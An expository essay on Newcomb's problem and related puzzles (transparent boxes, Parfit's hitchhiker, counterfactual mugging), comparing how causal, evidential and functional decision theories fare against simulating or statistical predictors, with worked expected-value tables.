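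Aaronson also distinguishes two kinds of unpredictability. A brain might resemble a computer with a random-number generator, in which case the Predictor could know the probability *p* that a person will one-box without knowing the outcome. Its best forecast would be right with probability *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is larger, so if someone had a 70 per cent chance of one-boxing, it would be right only 70 per cent of the time. Aaronson reserves the word "freedom" for a stronger kind of unpredictability, called Knightian after the economist Frank Knight, in which nobody can reliably assign even the probabilities. A Predictor facing such a person could not work out how likely its forecast was to be wrong.

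A simulation also has to finish before the Predictor offers the boxes. Neal normally assumes a computer that can run the simulation faster than real time. A slower Predictor could delay the participant, for instance by placing them in a strong gravitational field, where time passes more slowly. Accepted physics permits this, although Neal calls such methods "utterly impractical".

These difficulties largely disappear if the agent is a program on an ordinary digital computer. Engineers design such computers so that their contents can be copied exactly, despite the quantum behaviour of the hardware. The program's environment must also be artificial, because a video feed from the outside world would bring in events the Predictor can't reproduce. Any random numbers must come from a source the Predictor can copy. If these conditions hold, the Predictor can predict the program's choice perfectly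 by running a duplicate on a faster machine.

### Agents that defy the forecast

Even exact copying doesn't make every program predictable. Let predict() be any prediction program, and consider an agent that consults it:

```
defiant():
    forecast = predict(defiant)
    if forecast is "one-box", return "two-box"
    otherwise, return "one-box"
```

Any answer predict() gives about this agent is wrong. If predict() simulates the agent, it must also simulate the agent running predict(), which simulates the agent again, and so on forever. So no prediction program can be right about every agent.

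The argument works only if the agent can complete the Predictor's calculation. Suppose the agent must choose within a billion steps, but the forecast takes two billion. The agent then runs out of time and does whatever its code specifies in that case, which the Predictor can foresee by running the code to the end. A human participant can't carry out a computation that tracks their own brain, so the argument does not rule out a Predictor that simulates people, as long as it does not reveal its forecast to them.

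Some agents are hard to predict even though they aren't trying to be. In the offer described earlier, an agent can pay $1 for one of two boxes, and the seller has put $3 in each box that it predicted the agent wouldn't buy. A CDT agent that leans towards the first box will suspect that the seller predicted this, so it will begin to prefer the second, and then the same reasoning will lead it back to the first. Neal argues that in Newcomb insurance, a related problem with a sequence of decisions, CDT reasoning can amount to randomising in one's head. He doubts that it is reasonable to assume near-perfect simulation in such cases, because unstable deliberation could amplify even the tiniest inaccuracy. The standard problem is easier for a Predictor in this respect, because a CDT agent that is sure it isn't a simulation prefers two boxes whatever the prediction, so it has no reason to keep changing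 its mind.

### Whether any method fits the whole story

In *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, J. L. Mackie (1977) considers a predictor who has been right about everyone who has played so far. He thinks that no method of prediction would satisfy everything readers naturally take the paradox to specify, and he concludes, in a passage that Neal quotes, that "no conceivable kind of situation" does.

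In the natural specification, the predictor must be almost always right and must already have acted, and the player must still have a real choice that can't affect the closed box. Backward causation would violate the last condition, and Mackie calls the question of what to do "idle" if the player's character rigidly determines the choice. He also considers games that the player can repeat, in which a reputation for one-boxing might benefit the player, but he thinks they go against the spirit of the problem. José Luis Bermúdez is not convinced that Mackie covered every possibility, though he sees little point in inventing ever more elaborate explanations of the predictor's powers.

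Neal presents his statistical Predictor as an answer to such doubts, but Mackie's claim concerns a highly accurate seer. Neal grants that simulation may break the terms of the problem, and if it does, he agrees with Mackie that nobody could face a nearly perfect Predictor.

He raises a further difficulty with very exact simulations. If a simulation matched the participant so closely that neither could do anything the other didn't, it might not be a distinct conscious being. Then, in some sense, the prediction would not come before the choice.

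The blog post *against newcomb* (thiagovscoelho, 2025) uses Mackie's remark that the situation "simply cannot occur" as a motto, and adds that anyone who thinks they are in it should think again. The second claim is about evidence, and it can be true even if the situation is possible. An agent that has watched hundreds of correct predictions has to explain them. According to Slezak, the philosopher Phyllis McKay suggested in 2004 that such an agent might come to suspect "very cleverly arranged cheating".

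That suspicion can change what CDT recommends. Suppose the agent has a credence of *c* that a hidden trick fills or empties the box according to its actual choice. One-boxing then gains M − K if there is a trick and loses K if there isn't, so its advantage is

*c*(M − K) − (1 − *c*)K = *c*M − K.

This is positive when *c* is above K/M, which is 0.1 per cent with the usual prizes and 10 per cent with Mackie's. With the usual prizes, a slight suspicion of simulation or cheating is enough to favour taking one box, and a long perfect record is a reason to have that suspicion. So it may matter little to a follower of CDT whether near-perfect accuracy strictly requires simulation.

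Slezak objects that McKay has no right to retell the story this way. In his view, the Predictor's supernatural powers create the puzzle, and asking how they work only distracts from its logic. He expresses that logic in two statements, "I choose the opposite of whatever the demon predicts" and "The demon predicts whatever I choose". Together they imply "I choose the opposite of whatever I choose", which resembles the liar paradox ("This sentence is false"). He concludes that there is no right choice and that the dispute between EDT and CDT is misconceived.

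The contradiction comes from the first statement, which is not part of Newcomb's problem. Slezak has identified a real temptation, because an agent that wants $1,001,000 must take both boxes after the Predictor has predicted that it will take only one. But an agent that simply takes both boxes, or only the opaque box, isn't trying to do the opposite of the prediction. It can choose without contradicting itself, and the Predictor can predict its choice correctly.

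Slezak also rejects the usual causal account, in which an earlier brain state leads to both the forecast and the choice. He argues that if the Predictor scans a state that precedes the decision, the agent might still decide differently, and if it scans the decision itself, the forecast can't come first without backward causation. But Slezak's own demon is right only 95 per cent of the time, so some agents could still choose differently from its forecast. His experiment with electrodes also relies on an earlier brain state.

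Maitzen and Wilson, in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress* (2003), also deny that the problem has a solution. They argue that its set-up generates a regress and is therefore ill-formed, however reliable the Predictor is. Neal's statistical version poses a problem for any such view. Someone with enough money and few scruples could stage it, and each participant would take one or two boxes and keep the contents, so a critic who calls the set-up incoherent has to explain which part of this could not happen.

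### One problem or several

Neal in effect treats the versions as different problems, since he would take both boxes if the Predictor uses statistics and one if it simulates participants. He uses this distinction to challenge an argument for EDT. Many people find one-boxing most compelling when the Predictor is almost never wrong, and defenders of EDT cite that intuition as support. But if only simulation can be that accurate, CDT also recommends one-boxing in those cases, so the intuition doesn't support EDT over CDT.

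This argument works only if simulation is the only credible way to predict with high accuracy. That is doubtful, because a predictor could also be accurate if the agent's dispositions are settled or if it makes its forecast shortly before the choice. The argument also doesn't resolve the dispute at moderate accuracy, since EDT and CDT disagree at any reliability above 0.5005. Neal wonders whether FDT might have a distinct role in the cases in between, where the Predictor's model is too accurate to count as statistics but not accurate enough to be conscious. He finds it hard to say without a better understanding of consciousness. Predictors that prove what a program returns seem to be examples of such cases.

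David Lewis treated the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem as a single problem. He proposed predicting the agent's choice by making a replica of the agent, putting it in a replica of the agent's predicament, and watching whether it takes the thousand. An atom-for-atom copy would work well. Lewis still favoured taking both boxes, and Leslie complains that Lewis did not accept the force of his own points.

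Leslie imagines a universe whose two halves are identical, so each person has an exact double. If he throws a stone to kill a bird, his double must do the same. He calls this "quasi-causing" the other throw. He grants that it isn't true causation but thinks it is just as good for making sure that things get done. A two-boxer can reply that the guarantee holds only while the doubles remain exact. If a replica matches the agent nine times in ten, neither one's choice ensures the other's.

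Lewis's example also avoids the objection that a simulation might not be conscious, because few people would doubt that a flesh-and-blood duplicate is. The original would then have to consider whether it was the duplicate. Lewis could still recommend taking two boxes if each of them keeps the thousand it takes and cares only about its own money, as with Carlsmith's selfish copies. That recommendation would be harder to defend if both wanted the original to be rich.

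Lewis argues that the prisoner's dilemma is itself a Newcomb's problem, with each prisoner as a more or less accurate replica of the other. Neal illustrates this with two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, who are about to flee the country. Each has arranged for the other to receive $1,000,000, and each can secretly change that payment into $1,000 for herself. Alice's payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with Sue's choice in place of the forecast. Lewis calculated that EDT recommends cooperation if the average of *r*₁ and *r*₂ is above the familiar threshold of 0.5005.

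Neal denies that Sue is much like a Predictor that simulates Alice. If Sue's choice counts as a forecast of Alice's, it is an equally good forecast of what Mary, another embezzler of the same type, would do. He therefore compares the case to his impersonal problem, in which everyone gets the same forecast, and thinks Alice should take the $1,000.

Followers of EDT can accept everything Neal says about Mary and still advise Alice to cooperate. Arif Ahmed grants that Newcomb's problem is science fiction that no real person will ever face, even if the Predictor is right only 90 per cent of the time. He still holds that EDT and CDT conflict in the prisoner's dilemma, because Alice may think that she and Sue share a chancy process of deliberation, and she can't know how her own deliberation will end until she decides. Neal finds this odd, since Ahmed dismissed the idea that a lesion could affect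 how Susan decides.

Neal works out how much evidence Alice's choice would provide. If her knowledge of embezzlers is equivalent to having seen a number of them in this situation, half of whom cooperated, then her own choice adds one more case.

| Cases Alice has seen | Chance that Sue cooperates if Alice does | Chance that Sue cooperates if Alice doesn't | EDT's advantage for cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
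| 10 | 54.5% | 45.5% | $89,909 |
| 100 | 50.5% | 49.5% | $8,901 |
| 1,000 | 50.05% | 49.95% | −$1 |

These figures hold even if Sue doesn't reproduce any of Alice's thoughts. EDT's advice changes between the second and third rows only because Alice has learned more about other embezzlers. Her own choice then gives her too little evidence about Sue to be worth $1,000.

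## When the agent can see the prediction

In the standard problem, the agent can at best infer the prediction from what it knows about the Predictor's method, but in the transparent version it sees the result of the prediction before choosing. Both boxes are transparent. The small one holds $1,000, as usual, and the large one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. One-boxing means taking only the large box. Yudkowsky and Soares credit this version to Gary Drescher, who published it in 2006, although *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978) contains an early form.

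The agent now knows exactly what it would receive from each act. But it becomes less clear what the Predictor is forecasting, because the agent can respond differently to a full box and an empty one.

### Four policies

An agent that doesn't randomise has four possible policies. Suppose the Predictor keeps the original rule, filling the large box if and only if it expects the agent to one-box.

| Policy | Seeing a full box | Seeing an empty box | Which forecast would be correct |
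|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | One-boxes | One-boxes | Only "one-box" |
| Always two-box | Two-boxes | Two-boxes | Only "two-box" |
| Comply | One-boxes | Two-boxes | Either |
| Defy | Two-boxes | One-boxes | Neither |

An agent that always does what it sees predicted makes either prediction true, so the Predictor's accuracy doesn't determine what is in the box. Two Predictors that never make mistakes could make different predictions about this agent. It would leave with $1,000,000 if predicted to take one box and $1,000 if predicted to take both.

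The defiant program described earlier had to calculate the forecast before it could do the opposite. A transparent box reveals the forecast, so even a very simple agent can defy it, making every forecast false. Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* points out that no Predictor can follow the original rule for every possible agent.

The usual solution is to base the rule on what the agent would do in one particular situation. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), the Predictor fills the box if and only if it predicted that the agent would one-box "upon seeing it". Each policy specifies one response to a full box, so a correct forecast always exists. The complying agent gets the million. The defying agent would take both boxes if it saw a full one, so it finds the box empty, takes only that box, and leaves with nothing. The Predictor was still right,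 because it forecast only what the agent would do with a full box.

*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* also considers a rule under which the Predictor leaves the box empty if and only if it expects the agent to two-box on seeing it empty. This rule reverses which of the last two policies earns more. The defying agent now finds a full box and takes both boxes, for $1,001,000, while the complying agent gets only $1,000.

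### Forecasting what never happens

Under the full-box rule, a Predictor that expects two-boxing leaves the box empty, so the situation it made a forecast about never occurs. If the agent is a program, there is still a definite fact for the Predictor to get right:

```
agent(box):
    if box is "full", return "one-box"
    otherwise, return "two-box"
```

A Predictor can find this fact by running agent("full") or by reading the second line, whatever input the real program later receives. Only running the agent creates a process that receives "full" as input. If the agent were a person, that process might be a conscious being looking at a million dollars.

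People's responses to situations they never face are harder to establish, and so is a Predictor's skill at forecasting them. In Arbital's version, everyone who has seen a full box has taken only that box. Some people who saw an empty one were indignant, presumably because they thought they would have taken only the full box if they had seen one. Arbital infers that these people were probably wrong about themselves, because the Predictor has been successful in the cases that can be tested.

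This inference can fail. Suppose half of all participants would one-box on seeing a full box, and a cautious Predictor recognises only a tenth of them but never fills the box for anyone else. Its record in testable cases is perfect, yet nine in ten of the people who would have one-boxed find an empty box. The relevant probability for an agent choosing a policy is that of a full box given that it would one-box, which is only 0.1 here.

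An agent can also make its response depend on something outside itself. Arbital describes a trick that it credits to Yudkowsky and Jack LaSota. The agent has until the end of the day to choose, and resolves to one-box if and only if the S&P 500 share index rises that day. If the agent sees a full box, it can infer that the Predictor expects a rise and buy options that pay out if the index goes up. This information could easily be worth more than a million dollars. But the trick requires a Predictor that can forecast the stock market, which it couldn't do just by simulating the agent in a closed room or analysing its code.

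### What the theories recommend

Once the agent sees a full box, CDT assigns $1,001,000 to two-boxing and $1,000,000 to one-boxing. If the box is empty, the values are $1,000 and $0. EDT gives the same values, because the choice can't provide further evidence about contents the agent has already seen. An EDT agent that imagines two-boxing in front of a full box concludes that the Predictor has made a mistake, and still expects to keep the million. Agents that follow either theory therefore always two-box, so an accurate Predictor almost always shows them an empty box.

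An FDT agent one-boxes even when it can see the million. If its procedure returned "two-box" on seeing a full box, the Predictor would probably have left the box empty. If the agent sees an empty box, it takes both, because under the full-box rule the forecast doesn't depend on what it does when the box is empty.

Comparing the policies ex ante requires a model of the Predictor's errors. Suppose that, whatever the agent's policy, the Predictor correctly forecasts the agent's response to the relevant box with probability 0.99 and otherwise forecasts the opposite. Under the full-box rule, a complying agent finds the million with probability 0.99 and takes the $1,000 when the box is empty, so its policy is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. The same calculation for each policy gives these values.

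| Policy | Rule about the full box | Rule about the empty box |
|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Always two-box | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| Comply | $990,010 | $10,990 |
| Defy | $10,010 | $990,990 |

Complying is the best policy under the full-box rule, and FDT recommends it too. Complying is better than always two-boxing when R is above M/(2M − K), or about 0.50025. Under the empty-box rule, the best policy is to defy. An agent that defies leaves $1,000 behind and gets nothing whenever the Predictor mistakenly shows it an empty box.

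The transparent version is awkward for followers of EDT who defend one-boxing by its better average return, as Arif Ahmed and Huw Price do. One-boxers also have the better average here, yet EDT recommends two-boxing. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold so that it couldn't see the large box. If the Predictor forecasts what the agent will do blindfolded, the blindfold is worth $979,000 to the agent, the difference between $990,000 and $11,000. Similarly, in Pollock's story, an EDT agent paid to avoid a test that would reveal the contents.

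Committing to one-boxing in advance would also work. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* notes that an EDT agent would have to understand the whole situation, and have a chance to commit, before it learned what was in the boxes. An agent that walks into the room and immediately sees the contents has no such chance.

Schwarz accepts that almost all one-boxers leave with a million dollars and most two-boxers with $1,000, but still considers two-boxing rational because it guarantees $1,000 more than one-boxing would. David Lewis defended two-boxers in the standard problem on similar grounds in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, arguing that they never had any choice about whether to have a million, because there were no millions to be had when they chose. When the box is transparent and empty, a two-boxer can see that the million isn't there.

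Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a correct theory should endorse its own use, and that CDT and EDT fail this test because their agents would commit themselves to one-boxing if they had advance notice. Schwarz is evaluating the act of an agent that already sees the million, while Yudkowsky and Soares are evaluating the policy that made the million likely to be there. Some people do reason about the policy. When Schwarz taught the standard problem to undergraduates, many of the one-boxers eventually agreed that their reasoning also supported one-boxing with transparent boxes, so they weren't following EDT.

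### An agent that may be the simulation

CDT and EDT both give a different answer if the Predictor shows a simulation of the agent a full box and fills the real box only if the simulation one-boxes. Suppose the simulation is perfect and cares about the real agent's winnings. The Predictor never shows the simulation an empty box, so an agent that sees one knows it is real and takes both boxes. An agent that sees a full box could be either the real agent or the simulation.

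If the agent is real, one-boxing costs it $1,000. If it is the simulation, one-boxing lets the real agent leave with $1,000,000 instead of $1,000, assuming the real agent also one-boxes. If the agent considers these possibilities equally likely, CDT favors one-boxing by ($999,000 − $1,000)/2 = $499,000. An agent that expects to two-box has an even stronger reason to change its mind. The real agent would never see a full box in that case, so an agent that sees one must be the simulation, and one-boxing would get the real agent $1,000,000.

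For an EDT agent who sees a full box, two-boxing is now evidence that the agent is the simulation, rather than that the Predictor has made a mistake. In that case, the real agent will find an empty box and get $1,000. One-boxing is evidence that the real agent will get $1,000,000, so EDT favours it by $999,000.

If the Predictor uses a proof to work out how the agent would respond to a full box, no simulated agent sees a full box. An agent that knows this can trust what it sees, so both theories again recommend two-boxing. EDT's recommendation therefore depends on the Predictor's method when the box is transparent, although EDT recommends one-boxing under either method when the box is opaque. CDT's recommendation depends on the method in both cases.

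### Whether the Predictor has to lie

The post *Omega lies* objects that a supposedly trustworthy Predictor has to deceive its own simulation. In the standard problem, the Predictor tells the simulated agent that it has already made its decision, which isn't yet true. With transparent boxes, it also shows the simulation a million dollars, even though the real box will stay empty if the simulation two-boxes. The post argues that the usual reasoning works only because the simulation believes what it is told.

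One commenter suggests that the Predictor could tell the agent that either this is a simulation or the prediction has already been made. The statement is true in both cases, but it may change how the agent chooses. Another commenter points out that the agent might then care about simulated money too. A third points out that it might try to withhold its answer, since the Predictor would probably switch the agent off once it answered.

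Another reply is that statements made to a simulation are about the simulated world, where the box is full. The Predictor is then honest, but the agent learns only that the box in its own world is full, and that box may not be the one with real money. On either reply, an agent that knows about the simulation can't take seeing the million as proof that the real box is full. The objection therefore weakens the case for two-boxing more than it undermines the coherence of the problem.

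The post concedes that a Predictor that doesn't simulate the agent isn't exactly lying, but adds that it still estimates how the agent would react to false information from a source the agent trusted. But estimating a reaction doesn't involve telling the agent anything, just as a shopkeeper who works out what customers would do at a lower price hasn't offered them that price. A Predictor of this kind therefore isn't lying, but it also gives CDT and EDT agents no reason to doubt that the million in front of them is real.

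### Parfit's hitchhiker

The philosopher Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem has the same structure in a more natural setting. An agent is dying in the desert when a driver offers it a lift to the city in return for $1,000 from a cash machine on arrival. The driver can't enforce the deal, but she can detect lies with 99 per cent accuracy, perhaps by watching the agent's face. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000.

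An agent that has reached the city gains nothing more by paying, so CDT and EDT both recommend keeping the $1,000. If the agent can foresee this in the desert, it can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave it there. FDT recommends paying. If the driver is equally good at recognising honest and dishonest promises, the two policies have these ex ante values:

paying: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990

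refusing: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) = −$990,000.

Paying is better by $979,010, exactly the advantage of complying over always two-boxing in the transparent problem. Reaching the city corresponds to seeing a full box, and paying corresponds to leaving the $1,000 behind. An agent left in the desert has no further choice, so the driver's rule concerns only what the agent would do in the city. No policy can therefore make every forecast false.

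The driver's method also matters. Reading a face reveals what the agent now intends or expects to do. The agent does most of the predicting, by working out what it will do in the city, and the driver only has to detect the result. An agent that predicts its own behaviour badly might sincerely promise to pay, get the lift, and then refuse. Reading a face also doesn't create a copy of the agent, so an agent that has reached the city has no reason to suspect that it is a simulation. The argument that led CDT and EDT agents to one-box therefore doesn't give them a reason to pay here.

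Yudkowsky and Soares observe that some philosophers would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes. They suggest that the vivid threat of death, or the thought of betraying someone who saved the agent's life, may explain the difference, and they distrust intuitions that depend so much on framing. But a promise and a debt of gratitude are real reasons to pay. An agent that values keeping its word at more than $1,000 will pay under CDT and EDT as well. The intuition that the agent should pay supports FDT only if people still have it when the agent cares only about its own life and money.

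### A Predictor that never makes mistakes

Arbital stipulates that the Predictor could be wrong next time. If it were certain to be right, an agent looking at a full box would have to regard two-boxing as impossible. EDT then couldn't assign a value to two-boxing, because the agent can't condition on something with probability zero. Any positive error rate removes this problem, and EDT then recommends two-boxing.

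An occasional error also gives agents a reason to care about situations they would otherwise never reach. Against an infallible Predictor under the full-box rule, complying and always one-boxing are both worth $1,000,000, because neither agent ever sees an empty box. When R is 0.99, complying is worth $10 more.

Errors matter more in infra-Bayesianism, a framework that Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alex Appel. The podcast AXRP (2021) introduces it as a modification of Bayesian decision theory for environments that an agent can't fully describe, or that can simulate the agent and respond to what it will do. The agent judges each of its policies by the worst result across all the policies that the Predictor might have forecast, leaving out cases in which its act contradicts the forecast. *Belief functions and decision theory* excludes those cases by giving the agent an infinite reward ("Nirvana")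 in them, so they are never the worst. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* instead treats them as logical contradictions and removes their probability.

In the standard problem, a one-boxer can rule out the forecast "two-box", so one-boxing guarantees $1,000,000, while two-boxing guarantees only $1,000. The method also works with transparent boxes under the empty-box rule. An agent that defies would contradict the forecast if it saw an empty box, so it can rule out seeing one and count on $1,001,000.

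Under the full-box rule, this reasoning fails if the Predictor is infallible. Suppose the agent complies, but the Predictor expected it always to two-box. The box is empty, and the agent takes both boxes, as predicted. The two policies differ only when the box is full, which this agent never sees, so nothing contradicts the false forecast. Complying therefore guarantees only $1,000, the same as always two-boxing, so the agent has no reason to prefer it.

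Suppose that the Predictor accidentally does the opposite of what it intended 1 per cent of the time. Even if it expects two-boxing, it fills the box once in a hundred rounds on average, and an agent that complies then contradicts the forecast by one-boxing. The false hypothesis that the Predictor expects two-boxing every time therefore loses 1 per cent of its remaining probability each round, which leaves about 37 per cent of the original probability after 100 rounds and less than 0.005 per cent after 1,000. A hypothesis on which the Predictor is wrong about the agent in only a few rounds keeps more of its probability, but those rounds hardly affect the average payoff. In a long enough series, the worst case for complying therefore approaches the $990,010 a round that it earns when the Predictor has the agent's policy right, while always two-boxing still earns $11,000.

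Failing against an infallible Predictor may not count against the framework. An agent that learns from experience has to abandon a hypothesis when it sees something the hypothesis rules out. If the agent was certain that an infallible Predictor would leave the box empty, and then sees a million dollars in it, it has more reason to doubt its belief about the Predictor than to keep acting on it.

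## Counterfactual mugging and threats that rely on copies

An agent that follows the best policy usually has a million dollars in front of it when the boxes are transparent, but in the counterfactual mugging it can end up with only a loss. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes an honest Predictor that tosses a fair coin and then explains the rules to an agent. If the coin had landed heads, the Predictor would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would hand over $100 on tails. The coin landed tails, so the Predictor asks for $100.

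The agent has never heard of the game before and will never meet the Predictor again. With advance notice, it could have signed a contract to lose $1,000 if it refused to pay, but now it is too late. Nesov also stipulates that the coin is deterministic. Even if quantum mechanics implies many parallel worlds, the coin lands tails in nearly all of them, so the agent can't justify paying by supposing that it makes a counterpart in another world rich. According to a comment under the post, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had reported a similar case, by Korff, in 2007.

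### What a policy of paying is worth

Against a perfect Predictor, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 before the toss, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. If the Predictor forecasts both policies with reliability R, the values are

paying: ½ × R × $10,000 − ½ × $100

refusing: ½ × (1 − R) × $10,000.

Paying is the better policy when R is above 0.505. In general, the threshold is ½ + D/(2G) for a reward G and a demand D. This is EDT's threshold in Newcomb's problem, with G in place of M and D in place of K.

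| R | Paying | Refusing | Advantage of paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $2,450 | $2,500 | −$50 |
| 0.505 | $2,475 | $2,475 | $0 |
| 0.6 | $2,950 | $2,000 | $950 |
| 0.9 | $4,450 | $500 | $3,950 |
| 1 | $4,950 | $0 | $4,950 |

R is harder to check here than in Newcomb's problem. On heads, the Predictor acts on its forecast but never asks for money. On tails, it asks for money regardless of any forecast. No round therefore includes both a forecast the Predictor acted on and the choice it predicted. The Predictor could fix this by recording a forecast before every toss, which observers could compare with what people do on tails.

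### Knowing that the coin landed tails

The Predictor's method matters more in counterfactual mugging than in Newcomb's problem. When the box is opaque in Newcomb's problem, EDT recommends one-boxing whether the Predictor simulates the agent or proves what it will do. In the mugging, the agent knows that the coin landed tails. Its choice may still be evidence about what the Predictor would have forecast, but on tails no payment depends on the forecast. An agent that pays expects to be $100 poorer, so EDT recommends refusing. CDT also recommends refusing, because paying causes only the loss. If nobody simulates the agent, neither theory gives it a reason to pay, even when R is 1.

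FDT recommends paying, but only in the version that compares whole policies by their value before any observation. An agent that first takes tails as given and then considers what would follow from each output of its procedure also finds that paying costs $100.

Paying in the counterfactual mugging requires a stronger commitment to policies than one-boxing with transparent boxes does. An agent that sees a million dollars and takes one box usually has the million because of that policy. In the mugging, the coin alone decides who is asked to pay, and nobody who is asked gains anything by paying. Someone could consistently take one transparent box, because people who do so end up richer, and still refuse to pay the $100. Payers are richer only on average across all rounds, including those in which the coin landed heads.

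The self-locating beliefs that Cooper and colleagues propose would give an agent following CDT a reason to pay even without a simulation. Cooper and colleagues extend their results to agents with several possible observations by assessing the response to each observation while holding the other responses fixed. An agent told that the coin landed tails could then identify with the forecast of its response to tails, which determines the reward on heads. If the Predictor is perfect, the agent has a credence of one half in being that forecast, and paying has an expected value of $4,950 under CDT. If the Predictor is imperfect, the break-even reliability is again 0.505.

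Cooper and colleagues allow this so that CDT can match the best policy even for twins with different observations. The result is odd in counterfactual mugging, where the agent gives even odds to being part of what happens on heads even though an honest Predictor has just told it that the coin landed tails.

### When the Predictor simulates the request

Suppose instead that on heads the Predictor simulates the agent, tells the simulation that the coin landed tails, and asks it for $100. As with transparent boxes, the simulation hears something false, so an agent that knows about the procedure can't be sure that the coin really landed tails. If the agent is real, paying costs it $100. If it is the simulation, paying causes the Predictor to give the real agent $10,000. Let *s* be the agent's credence that it is the simulation, and suppose that it cares about the real agent's winnings in either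 case. CDT recommends paying when

*s* × $10,000 > (1 − *s*) × $100, which simplifies to *s* > 1/101.

Exactly one agent receives the request on each outcome of the toss, so *s* should be one half under any of the usual rules for self-locating belief. CDT and EDT then both value paying at $4,950, which equals the ex ante figure. In Newcomb's problem, EDT's figure was about twice CDT's because the real and simulated agents both chose, but here only one of them faces the request.

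An agent that is unsure of the Predictor's method has reason to pay even if it only slightly suspects simulation. A Predictor that doesn't simulate anyone asks for money only on tails, while one that uses simulations asks the real agent on tails and a simulated agent on heads. If the agent's prior credence that the Predictor uses simulations was *c*, then *s* is *c*/(1 + *c*), which is above 1/101 when *c* is above 1 per cent. If the Predictor runs the simulation before tossing the coin, a simulated payment earns the $10,000 only half the time, and the threshold for *s* rises to 1/51.

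### Whether extra simulations justify bad bets

This reasoning seems to go wrong when the Predictor runs more than one simulation. Suppose that it demands $101 on tails and offers only $100 on heads. A policy of paying loses an average of 50 cents a round. But if the Predictor runs two simulations on heads, a thirder gives a credence of 1/3 to being each of them and 1/3 to being the real agent. If the agent credits itself with the whole $100 whenever it is a simulation, paying seems to be worth

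2/3 × $100 − 1/3 × $101 = $33.

An agent that reasoned like this would pay every time it played, and the Predictor could make even worse bets look attractive by running more simulations.

The calculation counts the same reward twice. The Predictor gives the real agent $100 once, however many simulations agree to pay. Suppose that it picks one of the two at random and does what that simulation's choice implies. Each simulation then determines the reward only half the time, so the value of paying is

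2/3 × ½ × $100 − 1/3 × $101 = −$0.33,

and CDT recommends refusing. With N simulations, the agent is N times as likely to be a simulation as to be real, but each simulation has only 1/N of the influence. CDT's advantage for paying is therefore (G − D)/(N + 1), which is positive only when the reward is larger than the demand. More simulations make the figure smaller but never change its sign.

Cooper and colleagues build this correction into their definition of simulation-based beliefs, which averages each simulated choice's effect on the forecast. Without the correction, an agent could change its mind about a bet because the Predictor had run an extra simulation and ignored the result.

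Copies made by someone other than the Predictor are equally irrelevant. Suppose the Predictor uses no simulations, but a friend copies the agent and gives the copy the experience of hearing the request. The agent can no longer be sure that it is real. But if it is the friend's copy, paying achieves nothing, so the agent still has no reason to pay.

The correction does not remove the problem for every rule the Predictor might use, because the effect of one simulation's choice can depend on the other's. The following results apply to an agent that follows CDT with thirding, when the real and simulated agents can randomise independently.

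| When the Predictor gives the $100 on heads | What CDT endorses | Average result per round |
|---|---|---|
| If a simulation chosen at random pays | Refusing | $0 |
| If at least one simulation pays | Paying with probability 0.495 | $12.25 |
| Only if both simulations pay | Refusing | $0 |
| | Paying with probability 0.505 | −$12.75 |
| | Paying | −$0.50 |

If one payment is enough, the bet is a good one for an agent that randomises, since it often wins the reward on heads but pays only about half the time on tails. If both simulations have to pay, an agent that expects its copy to pay knows that its own refusal would lose the whole $100. CDT then permits the losing policy as well as the best one, as it did for Dorothea, who could end up always defecting. The objection therefore still holds in a weaker form. Counting each copy's influence stops CDT from requiring an agent to accept the bad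 bet, but when both simulations must pay, an agent that already expects to accept it has no reason to stop.

### The case for refusing

Nesov grants that paying seems absurd once the coin has landed, because the loss is certain and nobody receives anything in return. He asks whether an agent that gives up real money for a "counterfactual benefit" can be said to win.

One commenter defends paying by imagining that the coin landed heads and the Predictor announced that it would have given the agent $10,000 if the agent had been willing to pay $100 on tails. The agent would then wish it were the sort that pays, and being that sort means paying when asked. Another commenter objects that heads and tails are no longer equally likely. An agent that has just been asked to pay on tails also has reason to wish it were the sort that refuses. The first wish matters more only because $10,000 is more than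 $100 and both outcomes once had the same probability, so the defence is incomplete without a reason to keep using the earlier probabilities.

Another comment describes a more ordinary case. Two tickets remain in a draw for $10,000, and while someone is out, his best friend buys one for him for $100. The ticket loses, and the friend asks for his money back. Most people would probably pay. But as other commenters note, friendship is a reason to pay, and the friend never made the prize conditional on a willingness to repay him. The case therefore gives little support to paying a stranger who did set such a condition.

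Willingness to comply may also depend on how small the demand is. Commenters raise it from $100 to fifteen murders, with the benefit on heads raised to match. Some still accept, while others answer that an agent who seems to face such a request has more reason to think it has gone insane. This is a reason to doubt the story, but it doesn't show what an agent should do if the story is true.

Another objection is that the agent might have met a different Predictor. In the comments on *Counterfactual Mugging*, "No-mega" gives $10,000 to anyone it predicts would refuse to pay Omega, and asks for nothing. If an agent will meet No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise, a policy of paying is worth (1 − *p*) × $4,950 and refusing is worth *p* × $10,000. Paying is better only if *p* is below 99/299, or about 33 per cent. One commenter makes the reward only ten times the demand, which lowers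 the threshold to 9/29, or about 31 per cent.

No-mega still matters after Omega has appeared. An agent that takes Omega's appearance into account but ignores how the coin landed is using only part of its information, and if it used all of it, it would refuse. An agent that evaluates policies consistently has to judge paying by the odds before either Predictor appeared. Believing that one may be a simulation does not avoid the difficulty, because No-mega also has to forecast how the agent responds to Omega's request and might do so by simulating the agent. An agent that hears the request could then be in No-mega's simulation, where refusing earns $10,000. If each Predictor runs one simulation when it needs a forecast, CDT's threshold for *p* is again 99/299.

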